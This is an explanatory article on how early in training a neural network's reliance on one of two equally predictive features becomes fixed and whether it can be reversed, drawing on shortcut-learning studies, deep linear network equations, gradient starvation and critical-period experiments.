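# How early in training a neural network's choice of feature becomes fixed, and whether it can be reversed

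## What it means for a network's choice of feature to be fixed

A neural network learns a task from examples, which usually contain more than one property that predicts the right answer. A photograph of an elephant, for instance, shows both the animal's outline and its wrinkled grey skin. A property that a network can use in this way is called a feature. Networks often come to rely heavily on one feature and make little use of others that would have worked as well. Researchers loosely call this the network's "choice" of feature, though the network does not deliberate. There is considerable evidence on when in training that choice becomes fixed and whether later training can reverse it, but also some confusion about what "fixed" means.

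In a constructed example, the training pictures show four shapes in four textures, and the label names the shape. Every circle is striped, every square is dotted, and so on, so texture predicts the label exactly as well as shape does. Two runs use the same pictures, network design and settings. They differ only in the seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training pictures. Both networks reach near-perfect accuracy on new pictures of the same kind. But when shown a striped square, network A outputs "circle" and network B outputs "square". Network A relies on texture and network B on shape, a difference that ordinary accuracy scores would not reveal.

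The closest real parallel is a text experiment in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which trained 270 small transformers (the design behind today's language models) to classify strings of parentheses. The models could use a counting rule, which requires as many closing as opening parentheses, or a stricter nesting rule, which also requires every closing parenthesis to have an earlier partner. The two rules agreed on every training string, and all the models reached at least 99% accuracy. On strings such as `())(`, where the rules disagree, the models fell into distinct groups, and for models of two or three layers the group depended on the training settings and the seed.

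Image networks trained from different seeds tend to differ in how strongly they prefer a feature. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) trained 15 copies of one image classifier from different seeds and measured how often each matched objects by shape rather than colour. The share of shape matches averaged 0.628, with a standard deviation of 0.049, at nearly identical accuracy. All the networks preferred shape, but the strength of the preference varied with the seed.

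### How training produces the choice

A network is a function $f$ with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights $w$. At each step, training measures the error on a small random batch of examples (the loss, $L$) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla L(w_t)$$

This procedure is gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla L$ records how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step. If the loss on an example with input $x$ and answer $y$ is half the squared error, the gradient works out as

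$$\nabla L = -\,\bigl(y - f(x;w)\bigr)\,\nabla f(x;w)$$

The factor $y - f(x;w)$ is the residual, the part of the answer that the network does not yet predict. It multiplies everything else, so the weights stop moving when the residual is zero.

Suppose run A's starting weights make texture (stripes) slightly easier to learn than shape (roundness). Texture soon accounts for most of the label, so the residual shrinks on every picture, and so does the gradient for learning shape. Shape still predicts the label just as well, but there is little error left for it to reduce.

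The order of the data can matter even when the starting weights are identical. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), every run of a given model started from the same pretrained weights, and only the batching of the examples was random. For each of the two best models, most of the five seeds did well on all three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two did much worse on all three.

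Most training recipes also lower the learning rate during training, often to almost zero. The weights then hardly change in the last steps, whatever the data contain, so a network's choice of feature can look fixed only because the updates are tiny. The learning rate can also affect which feature the network chooses. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that higher learning rates were associated with more reliance on shape, possibly because they add noise to training.

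### Measuring which feature a network follows

Reliance is the degree to which a network's output follows a given feature. The striped square is a conflict test of reliance, in which two features point to different answers and the output shows which one the network follows. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar task with four shapes and four textures. With a highly predictive texture, a small convolutional network (a standard design for images) scored 0.894 on pictures that kept the training pattern. On conflict pictures, its share of shape answers was 0.056 and its share of texture answers was 0.879.

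The best-known conflict images come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly classified these images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. The usual score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers.

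That ratio does not show how often a network names shapes or textures correctly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network naming 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one naming 80% and 20%. The score can therefore rise during training because the network has become worse at texture, even if it has not improved at shape. Kim and colleagues also found that many of the standard images are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could answer with any of their labels, they named the shape on only 4% of the images and the texture on 21%.

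A conflict test also does not measure how much a network needs each feature on ordinary pictures. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) suppressed one kind of information at a time and concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) objected that one kind of suppression may destroy more information about the category than another. It compared blurring, which removes texture, with distortion, which disrupts shape, at levels estimated to destroy similar amounts of that information. All five of the convolutional networks it tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which again suggests that they rely more on texture. The dispute is probably not over. For questions of timing, the safest evidence comes from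 tasks where the experimenter controls both features and applies the same test throughout training.

### Predicting well and being easy to learn

In the opening case the two features predict the label equally well, but one may still be easier to learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, the probability that it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied availability by making the feature's signal larger or by passing it through nonlinear transformations, then measured how far a network's reliance on the features departed from that of the statistically best classifier. In one experiment the colours of a circle and a square both predicted the label, and a standard image network tended to rely on the larger object's colour even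 when it was the less reliable predictor.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on strings of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum could compute. The other half contained a hard feature, which required computing whether digits differed, something no weighted sum can do. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it predicted the label only 80% of the time and the hard one predicted it 90% of the time. A feature like this is called a shortcut if it stops predicting the label in the situations the designers care about.

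Ease of learning also limits how much the seed can affect a network's choice of feature. When *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) made several cues in simple drawings equally predictive, colour dominated in every network design tested. Hermann and Lampinen likewise found that networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matched how easily those features could be read out of the network before any training. In such cases the choice may be fixed before the first training step, because one feature was much easier from the start. The opening case needs two features that are closely matched in how easy they are to learn.

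### Three senses of "settled"

The claim that a network's choice of feature is fixed at step $t$ of training can mean three things, each tested by a different experiment.

| Sense | What the experimenter does at step $t$ | The choice is settled if |
|---|---|---|
| Against noise | Copies the weights and trains each copy on with a new random data order | All the copies end up following the same feature |
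| Under the same data | Keeps training on unchanged data | The network goes on following the feature it follows now |
| Against changed data | Switches to data in which the other feature predicts better | The network still follows the old feature after further training |

The first sense can hold without the second. Suppose run B, the one that ends with shape, still follows texture at step 1,000. An experimenter makes twenty copies and gives each a new order of pictures. All twenty follow texture for a while, then turn to shape by step 10,000. The outcome no longer depended on noise by step 1,000, even though the network was still following texture. The averages of Ritter and colleagues show something similar. Their networks began training slightly on the colour side, at 0.448, and all of them then developed a shape bias.

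Run A shows how the second sense can hold without the third. At the end of training, texture predicts every label and the residual is close to zero, so another million steps on the same pictures would not change the network's choice of feature. Suppose the experimenter then reassigns the textures at random. Run A starts making mistakes, the residual grows again, and the gradient favours shape. The network might switch to shape within one pass through the data, or never. We can't tell which from the extra million steps, because the gradient wasn't pushing the network away from texture during them.

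Steady accuracy is weak evidence that a choice is fixed, even in the second sense. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes training runs in which a language model's accuracy on familiar sentences stayed stable while its behaviour kept swinging on sentences where two grammatical rules give different answers.

Copying a run partway through training varies only the later noise, because the starting weights have already had their effect. Many copying experiments also test whether the copies end in the same basin, a region of weights connected by straight lines without a rise in error, which is not necessarily the same as following the same feature. When the data is changed, a choice might survive if the rival feature is slightly more predictive but not if it is much more predictive, or survive at a low learning rate but not at a high one. A report that a choice "could not be reversed" is therefore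 of little use without the size of the change, the length of the retraining and the learning rate.

### Critical periods, in cats and in networks

Much of the discussion of early fixing borrows the term "critical period" from neuroscience. A critical period is a stretch of early development in which a temporary disturbance does lasting harm that the same disturbance would not do later. *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2025) traces the definition of critical periods in the cortex to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on kittens.

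In 1963 Wiesel and Hubel sewed one eye shut in kittens for three months. After the eye was reopened, cells in the visual cortex favoured the other eye, and this shift persisted even though both eyes now received equivalent input, as *Brief localised monocular deprivation in adults alters binocular rivalry predominance retinotopically* recounts. A year of closure in an adult cat produced no such shift. The kittens also saw very badly through the reopened eye, according to *Against cortical reorganisation*. Closing both eyes from birth affected the cells' responses less than closing one, and more than half of the cells still responded to both eyes. These comparisons led Hubel and Wiesel to suspect that the two eyes compete, according to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*.

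Two eyes competing for cortical cells look rather like two features competing for a network's output. But the kitten experiments involve two quantities, which eye drives the cells and how well the animal sees, and these do not always change together. Gorzek and Trachtenberg report that a cell's preference for one eye does not predict its contribution to depth vision, and that the loss of sight after early blur or a squint does not track the shift in eye preference.

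The same separation applies to networks. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017), which brought the term into machine learning, showed that blurred images early in training permanently lower a network's final accuracy, a lasting loss of skill. Run A, by contrast, follows texture but has lost no accuracy on its own task. A network could also lose the ability to resolve fine detail without changing which of two coarse features it follows.

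Skill does affect whether a choice can be reversed, because a network can only switch to a feature it can still learn. Hermann and Lampinen found that the neglected feature could often still be partly decoded from a trained network's internal activity, though sometimes less well than before training. If the training data later changes, the network may therefore be able to build on what it still represents of that feature.

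### Why the timing matters

Agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by reward for what they do, can learn the wrong goal, much as an image classifier can learn texture instead of shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, describe goal misgeneralisation as the case where an agent acts competently in unfamiliar situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests for this with what is in effect a conflict test, using game levels on which the intended goal and a stand-in lead to different behaviour. Agents that did badly on the intended goal in these levels had kept their skill but used it to pursue the stand-in, which training had never used as a reward.

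A designer who finds such an agent wants to know how hard it will be to correct, which depends on the sense in which the choice is fixed. If it is fixed only against noise, a new data order will not help, but more training or better data might. If it is also fixed under continued training on the same data, the designer has to change the data. If it withstands changed data too, the remaining options are a much stronger intervention or a fresh start, which discards more training the later it happens.

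Intervening as early as possible is not always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added safety material to a language model's training, starting at the beginning, after 20% of the text or after 60%. With ordinary text generation, the later starts often produced the safest models. With a generation method that steers away from text the model itself flags as harmful, starting at the beginning worked best. Starting earlier also meant more safety material in total, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of timing and quantity.

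## The mathematics of the race between two features

Run A came to rely on texture because texture was slightly easier to learn at the start, and learning it soon removed the error that would have driven the learning of shape. In a simple enough network, one can calculate how an early lead develops, how late another feature can still catch up, and what happens when the data change. The usual choice is a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add, without the thresholds and curves that let ordinary networks compute complicated functions. Its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, but its learning is more complicated because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations and found long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error, much as in simulations of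 nonlinear networks.

### The growth equation

Take a network with two inputs, texture $x_T$ and shape $x_S$, each scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Each input has its own chain of $L$ weights, and the network adds up the results:

$$f = w_T\,x_T + w_S\,x_S$$

Here $w_T$ is the product of the weights in the texture chain and $w_S$ the product of those in the shape chain (in the previous section, $w$ stood for all of a network's weights). If $x_T$ and $x_S$ have opposite signs in a conflict test, the output takes the sign of the feature with the larger product. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, calls such networks diagonal and reports that training biases them towards solutions that use few features.

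Suppose that all the weights in a chain start at the same positive value $a$, so that $w = a^L$. Training lowers half the mean squared error in very small steps, which lets us treat it as continuous. Time $t$ is then the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so one unit of time is 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. A small change in one weight of a chain changes the output by $x$ times the product of the other $L-1$ weights. Gradient descent therefore moves each weight at the rate

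$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^{L-1}\,r, \qquad r = \text{average of } x\,(y - f) \text{ over the data}$$

The quantity $r$ is the feature's correlation with the residual, or how much of the remaining error the feature could help to remove. All the weights in a chain move at the same rate, so they stay equal. For their product, the chain rule of calculus gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = L\,a^{L-1}\,\frac{da}{dt} = L\,w^{\,2-2/L}\;r$$

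Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found the same growth law for the strength of each pattern a deep linear network learns.

A feature's growth rate depends on how much error is left for it to correct and on the current size $w$ of its chain. With a single weight ($L=1$), the second factor is 1, so size makes no difference. With two weights, growth is proportional to $w$, like compound interest. With three, it is proportional to $w^{4/3}$, so a larger chain grows faster even in percentage terms.

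### What becomes of a head start

In the opening case, the two features are perfectly correlated with each other and with the label, so in the linear network $x_T = x_S = y$ on every example. Both features have the same correlation with the residual, $r = 1 - w_T - w_S$, and learning stops when the products $w_T$ and $w_S$ sum to 1.

For $L=2$, dividing the growth equation by $w$ shows that the logarithm of each product rises at the rate $2r$. The two logarithms rise together, so the ratio $w_T/w_S$ never changes. For $L=3$, the quantity that moves at the same rate in both chains is $w^{-1/3}$:

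$$\frac{d}{dt}\,w^{-1/3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}\,w^{-4/3}\cdot 3\,w^{4/3}\,r = -r$$

The difference between the two values of $w^{-1/3}$ therefore stays constant. It is a small fraction of either value when both products are tiny, but not when they are large.

If the texture product starts at 0.001 and the shape product at 0.0008, then for $L=2$ their ratio stays at 1.25, and they end at about 0.56 and 0.44. For $L=3$, the values of $w^{-1/3}$ start at 10 and 10.77, and their difference stays at 0.77. The products therefore end at about 0.84 and 0.16, the only positive values that sum to 1 and give this difference.

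| Weights per chain | What stays constant | Final texture | Final shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $w_T - w_S$ | 0.5001 | 0.4999 |
| 2 | $w_T / w_S$ | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | $w_S^{-1/3} - w_T^{-1/3}$ | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 4 | $w_S^{-1/2} - w_T^{-1/2}$ | 0.96 | 0.04 |

These numbers come from the growth equation, not an experiment. They assume very small steps, no noise from random batches, equal weights within each chain and features that never disagree. Some also depend on the starting scale. If both products start ten times smaller, the result for $L=2$ is the same, but the split for $L=3$ becomes about 0.95 to 0.05. The network with $L=2$ follows texture on every conflict example, even though it relies on shape nearly as much, so a conflict test that records only the winning answer could not distinguish it from the network with $L=4$.

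The timing follows the pattern Saxe and colleagues described. For $L=2$, the two products together make up 0.09 of the answer at time 2, 0.42 at time 3 and 0.84 at time 4. The error barely changes during the first half of the run, even though the ratio that determines which feature wins is present from the first step.

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, derived the same conserved differences for a wider class of networks, in which parallel stacks of layers, called pathways, all receive the same input and add their outputs together. The mathematics also applies to two perfectly correlated features because they amount to one input delivered twice. In simulations with 1,000 units per hidden layer, networks of depth 2 divided each pattern in the data roughly evenly between two pathways. At depth 7, each of the strongest patterns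 was almost entirely in one pathway, and changing the random seed changed which one. The trend was the same with ReLU and Tanh nonlinearities.

Shi and colleagues add that the random differences between pathways shrink as layers widen. In the limit of infinite width, these differences disappear and the pathways share everything equally, so depth can only amplify a difference that already exists.

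### How late an advantage can arrive

So far the two features have had equal values of $r$. Now suppose that shape is behind, and that partway through training its correlation with the residual becomes larger than texture's by an amount $\delta$. For $L=2$ the gap in logarithms then closes at a steady rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\ln\frac{w_T}{w_S} = 2\,(r_T - r_S) = -2\delta$$

In the worked example the gap is $\ln 1.25$, or about 0.22. With $\delta = 0.1$, shape needs $0.22/0.2$, or about 1.1 units of time, to catch up with texture. Texture grows at a rate of about 2 per unit of time, so it would get from 0.001 to 1 in $\ln(1000)/2$, or about 3.5 units. The advantage must therefore arrive before about time 2.3 for shape to be ahead by the time the network has solved the task.

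This is also an illustration. It assumes that $\delta$ is constant and that the residual stays near its full size until time 3.5, then vanishes at once. The residual actually shrinks gradually, so an advantage that shrinks with it would have to arrive somewhat earlier.

With three weights per chain, the deadline comes much sooner. Shape has to close a gap of 0.77 in $w^{-1/3}$. An advantage of 0.1 closes it at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, which takes 7.7 units. Texture alone needs about 9 units to solve the task, so the deadline is at about 1.3, roughly a seventh of the way through, compared with two-thirds for $L=2$. An advantage of 0.2 would delay the deadline to about 5.1. Even in this toy case, the fraction of training after which it is too late depends on both the number of weights per chain and the size of the advantage.

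Whether the deadline matters in the long run depends on what kind of advantage shape has. Suppose its signal becomes 10% stronger, which makes it more available in the sense of Hermann and colleagues but no more predictive. Then $r_S$ is 1.1 times $r_T$, both fall to zero together, and an advantage that arrives too late has no effect. If shape instead becomes the better predictor because texture has started to mispredict labels, the error doesn't go to zero while the network relies on texture, so shape keeps gaining after the deadline.

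### Gradient starvation

A feature can thus stop developing because another has already eliminated the error. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It showed that when one feature appears in every example of a class and a second in only some, the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a definition for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which penalises a network according to how little probability it gave the right class. Let $s_1$ be the strength of feature 1 in the data and $z_2^*$ the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

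$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Making feature 1 stronger makes the trained network respond less to feature 2, even though feature 2 itself has not changed. This has been proved for the case where feature 1 is the stronger of two features whose effects overlap slightly across the examples. The proof assumes two classes, a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output is practically a linear function of its weights.

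Under this theorem's assumptions, the loss has a single minimum, which training approaches from any starting weights. The stronger feature wins because of the data, whatever the seed, so the theorem does not cover run A's head start. If the data changed, the minimum would move, and further training would bring the weights toward it. The theorem therefore explains why a network neglects a useful feature, but not why it might fail to recover one.

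Pezeshki and colleagues experimented with ordinary nonlinear networks. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When a small shift made horizontal position alone just enough to separate the points, the network learned to ignore vertical position. Training for longer on the same data did not change this, nor did several standard changes to the training method.

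They also tested a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. In their analysis, the residual on each example settles at a positive value that depends only on the size of the penalty, so learning the first feature cannot reduce it to zero. The test used handwritten digits tinted red or green. Colour agreed with the label on 80% or 90% of the training pictures but on only 10% of the test pictures. Test accuracy was 23.7% with standard training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network given only grey pictures.

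The network trained with decoupling had still learned colour. On blank coloured pictures it scored 9.4%, exactly as badly as the standard network. But it had also learned the shapes of the digits, and these outweighed colour when both were present. This is good evidence that a vanishing residual held the second feature back, though the measured improvement is probably too large, because the researchers tuned every method with access to the test conditions.

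### When later data favour the loser

A starved feature stops growing, but in the linear model it doesn't shrink as long as the residual stays positive, so $w_S$ never falls below its starting value. If new data make texture unreliable, a residual reappears and shape starts to grow again. How fast it grows depends on how large $w_S$ is and how much more predictive shape now is.

This too can be calculated for $L=2$. Suppose that in the new data shape gives the label exactly, $y = x_S$, while texture has a correlation of $\rho$ with it. Working out $r$ for each feature and subtracting gives

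$$r_S - r_T = (1-\rho)\,(1 + w_T - w_S)$$

While texture is ahead, the second bracket is greater than 1, so the gap in logarithms closes at a rate of at least $2(1-\rho)$. It keeps closing until shape has overtaken texture. For a badly starved feature, take $w_T = 1$ and $w_S = 0.001$:

| Texture's correlation with the label in the new data | Share of labels texture gets right, with two equal classes | Time until shape overtakes |
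|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | about 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 95% | about 20 |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | about 200 |

These figures are approximate and rest on the same assumptions as the earlier examples. A fresh network with both products at 0.001 would need about 3.5 units to learn the task. When texture becomes useless, shape grows in the trained network exactly as it would in a fresh one, because texture no longer affects $r_S$. When texture is still right 99.5% of the time, the trained network keeps following texture, the worse feature, for about fifty times as long as it originally took to learn the task. A researcher who stopped retraining after 20 or even 100 units in this case could easily report that the choice was irreversible.

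How quickly the losing feature overtakes also depends on its size when the race ends. If the race had ended at 0.56 to 0.44, as in the worked example, shape would overtake in about 1 unit of time at a correlation of 0.9.

The same arithmetic describes run B, which relied on texture for a while and then switched to shape although the data never changed. This happens if shape predicted slightly better all along but started far behind. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) studies a related delay in networks with two input sources, such as sound and vision. It shows how the time a network spends relying on one source alone depends on the depth at which the network combines them, the statistics of the data and the starting weights. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (2023) gives exact solutions for two-layer networks that move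 from one task to another, including one that reverses what it has learned.

So the linear model predicts that the early choice of feature delays a later switch but does not prevent it, provided that the new data leave the network with errors that only a change of feature can remove. If the network can fit the new data perfectly while still relying on texture, the residual reaches zero before the switch happens, and the network keeps using texture. A learning rate that falls almost to zero has much the same effect, because the weights almost stop changing.

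There is also an artificial exception, a chain of exactly equal weights. The weights cannot pass through zero, because the gradient vanishes there, so the model could never learn to count a feature as evidence for the opposite answer. Any random start would avoid this by making the weights slightly unequal.

### Blocking one of two pathways

The fullest study of timing in this kind of network is *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023). They asked whether critical periods depend on anything specific to brains, or on the nonlinear units and falling learning rates of practical networks. To find out, they studied deep linear networks with a constant learning rate, which have none of these.

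Their first network has two pathways, A and B, like those of Shi and colleagues. It learns the properties of eight items, such as which of them share a trait. This task breaks down into eight independent patterns of different strength, and the network learns the stronger ones first. For each pattern, the contributions of A and B must add up to the pattern's full strength.

Kleinman and colleagues temporarily blocked pathway B by stopping all updates to its weights. The pathway still contributed to the output whatever it had already learned, so A only had to learn the rest. Each pathway had four layers with 100 units per layer, and both began with nearly the same weights. The block always lasted 150 epochs (passes through the data), but began at a different point in each run:

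- **At epoch 0.** Pathway A learned all eight patterns. When the block ended, there was no error left for B to reduce, and B stayed almost empty.
- **At epoch 400.** The network had already learned the four strongest patterns, and these stayed equally divided between A and B. Only the four weaker ones, which it had not yet learned, went to A.
- **At epoch 750.** The block had a negligible effect, and the pathways shared every pattern equally.

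The growth equation accounts for all three results. If two chains with $L=2$ both start at 0.001 and one is frozen for the first unit of time, the other grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the final split is about 0.88 to 0.12. Freezing the same chain for just as long after the residual has gone changes nothing, because neither chain would have moved anyway. The result at epoch 400 is perhaps the most useful of the three, because it shows that one network can have several sensitive periods, one for each pattern. In the model, each period ends when the network has learned its pattern.

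Kleinman and colleagues integrated the equations for a single pattern from 100 random starts, at network depths from 2 to 13. Blocking B for the first 15 epochs shifted the pattern towards A, more so in deeper networks. Blocking B for 15 epochs starting at epoch 100 had almost no effect at any depth.

A further experiment showed that the winning pathway kept B from learning. Kleinman and colleagues blocked B for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed the second-strongest pattern from what A could learn. After the block ended, B learned only that pattern. B had clearly kept its ability to learn, and it failed to learn the other patterns only because A had left no error to learn from. The result mirrors a 1972 experiment by R. W. Guillery, who damaged a small part of the open eye's retina in animals with the other eye closed. The closed eye later recovered only in the region corresponding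 to the damage.

These results concern pathways, not features such as shape and texture. Both pathways receive the same input, and Kleinman and colleagues point out that the network learned the same overall mapping no matter when the block came. No conflict test could distinguish the three runs, because their outputs agree on every input. Applying the results to run A requires assuming that the two pathways carry different information that happens to coincide in training. The equations allow this, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers also did not later change the data to favour B, so the lasting imbalance is evidence only that the division was settled while the data stayed the same.

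### When the history of training persists

A second set of experiments in the same paper does change the data. The task is matrix completion, or filling in the missing entries of a large table from the visible ones. Recommendation systems similarly predict how a customer would rate a film from a partial table of ratings. The problem is solvable if the table has low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns generate all its entries.

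Kleinman and colleagues used 100-by-100 tables and showed the network 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. The network represented the table as a product of $D$ matrices. The strength of each pattern in this product follows the growth law with exponent $2 - 2/D$, so strong patterns grow faster than weak ones. This difference leads a deep linear network that starts from small weights to a table with few patterns.

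Each network trained first on a table of rank 10, then on a table of rank 5 for another 30,000 epochs. A network with $D=3$ that switched early, by about epoch 10,000, had learned only some of the first table's patterns. It then found a low-rank solution and filled in the missing entries well. A network that switched late kept extra patterns from the first table and filled in the second table worse. This harm appeared only when the first table had the higher rank, since training first on a table of rank 2 or another table of rank 5 did no damage.

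Depth mattered here too, with the earlier training doing more harm to deeper networks, which were also more accurate without it. With $D=1$ the earlier training had no effect, because such a network adjusts only the observed entries and never learns to fill in the others. Without any earlier task, the error on the rank 5 table was 0.795 for $D=1$, 0.053 for $D=2$ and 0.0001 for $D=3$.

With 4,000 visible entries, the network ended with exactly five patterns no matter how late the switch came. The difference between the two conditions fits the account of reversal given above. With 2,000 visible entries, a table that still contains leftovers from the first task can match all of them, so the residual reaches zero and training does not remove the leftovers. When 4,000 entries are visible, the leftovers cause errors on those entries, and training removes them.

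Even 4,000 entries leave 6,000 unseen, so the data alone do not determine the right answer. The network probably finds it because it tends towards solutions with few patterns. When the network was trained on every entry, Kleinman and colleagues could solve the case of $D=2$ exactly, and neither the solution nor the simulation showed a critical period. They also repeated the 2,000-entry experiment with starting weights of different scales. Smaller weights lengthened the period in which the first task did no harm, but increased the harm after that.

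This is the clearest case in the linear theory of a choice that survives a change of data, and it required new data that more than one solution could fit. A late change of data can meet that condition. For example, if a designer adds pictures with new textures to run A's training, but the network can fit them by learning a few more textures, the change does not push it toward using shape.

### Larger steps and nonlinear units

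All of these results assume very small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, prove that the differences in the table above stay constant under that assumption for all $L > 2$, and then show how larger steps undo the result. Gradient descent with a step size $\eta$ cannot settle at a minimum where the loss curves more sharply than $2/\eta$, because each step overshoots by more than the last. For a pattern of strength 1, the curvature at a minimum is

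$$\lambda = L \sum_h w_h^{\,2-2/L}$$

where the sum runs over the pathways. For $L > 2$ this is largest when one pathway has everything and smallest when all have equal shares.

In their simulations, training with a large step began as the small-step theory predicts, with one pathway pulling ahead. The curvature then rose past the limit and the weights started to oscillate. These oscillations moved strength from the leading pathway to the others until the minimum was flat enough. For the worked example with $L=3$, the formula gives a curvature of about 2.6 at the split of 0.84 to 0.16, so any step above roughly 0.76 would destabilise that split. That is a very large step for a race that takes about 9 units of time, but the threshold falls as chains get longer. With 20 layers, a step above 0.1 destabilises a pathway that holds all the strength.

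Kim and Lee saw the same rebalancing in a small tanh network. Their proof applies only near the balanced solution, and they do not prove that every run gets there. The effect only evens out the shares of pathways that do the same job. It would reduce the winner's lead, which should make a later reversal faster, but it does not favour the feature that predicts better. Still, it means that a lead can shrink late in training on unchanged data, which the small-step equations rule out.

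Kleinman and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment with Tanh and ReLU units and found much the same result as with linear units, except that with ReLU a block in the middle of training also slightly affected patterns the network had partly learned. Some theory supports this similarity. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) extended the equations to networks with gates that switch linear pathways on and off for different inputs, which lets the networks compute nonlinear functions. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) then used such gated networks to describe how ReLU networks learn. Within each set of open gates, the pathways still compete for a shared residual.

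A nonlinear network can lose the ability to respond to a residual. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and if that happens on every example, the unit receives no gradient and its output stays at zero. The linear model gets stuck in a similar way only when a chain is at exactly zero. It may therefore understate how lasting early damage can be in ordinary image networks, where *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) found lower accuracy even after 160 further epochs on clean data.

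Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *A Minimal and Flexible Model for Investigating Critical Learning Periods*, use methods from statistical physics to analyse a solvable model with nonlinear units. A "student" network, whose units have S-shaped activation functions, learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. They first trained students for a million steps on an altered teacher, whose weights overlapped with the true teacher's by 85% to 95%, and then for four million steps on the true teacher. These students levelled off at a higher error than a student trained only on the true teacher for four million steps.

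Lee and colleagues attribute this to saddle points, regions where the gradient is small and learning nearly stops. Units that have not yet taken on distinct roles when the teacher changes can stall there. Such a stall could in principle end, but in practice a long one may be hard to tell from a permanent loss. These results are preliminary.

They also froze some of the student's units at the start. If the freeze lasted too long, those units never became active after being released, leaving the student with a smaller working network. When they added enough random noise to the teacher's answers, however, the units eventually became active. The noise probably worked for the same reason as spectral decoupling, by leaving some error for the idle units to reduce.

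## Experiments that deprive a network of information early in training

In the linear model, a network recovers from an early disturbance as long as it still makes errors on later data. Ordinary image networks recover less reliably. The evidence for this comes mainly from deprivation experiments, in which researchers withhold some information during the first part of training, restore it, and then measure what the network still cannot do. These experiments help show whether early learning persists when the data change, but most of them measure accuracy rather than which feature the network uses.

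### Early blur

Achille and colleagues designed their main experiment to imitate a cataract in infancy. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For the first $t_0$ epochs, they shrank each photograph from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then trained every network, including a control with $t_0 = 0$, on the sharp originals for 160 epochs.

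If the blur lasted beyond about epoch 40 to 60, the network ended up much less accurate than the control, with up to three times as many errors. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while an undisturbed network's accuracy is still rising fast. When it began much later, it did little or no harm.

The same pattern appeared in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and in ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with extra connections that help gradients reach the early layers. The ResNet result suggests that weak gradients in those layers did not cause it. The effect was stronger in deeper networks, as it is in the linear theory.

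Other disturbances did less lasting harm than blur. When Achille and colleagues turned the pictures upside down or swapped the class labels around, the network soon recovered its normal accuracy once they undid the change. When they replaced the pictures with random noise, some harm remained. It is surprising at first that noise did less harm than blur, because noise contains no information about the photographs and a blurred photograph contains quite a lot. Their explanation is that the network learns something false from blurred pictures, namely that images have no fine structure.

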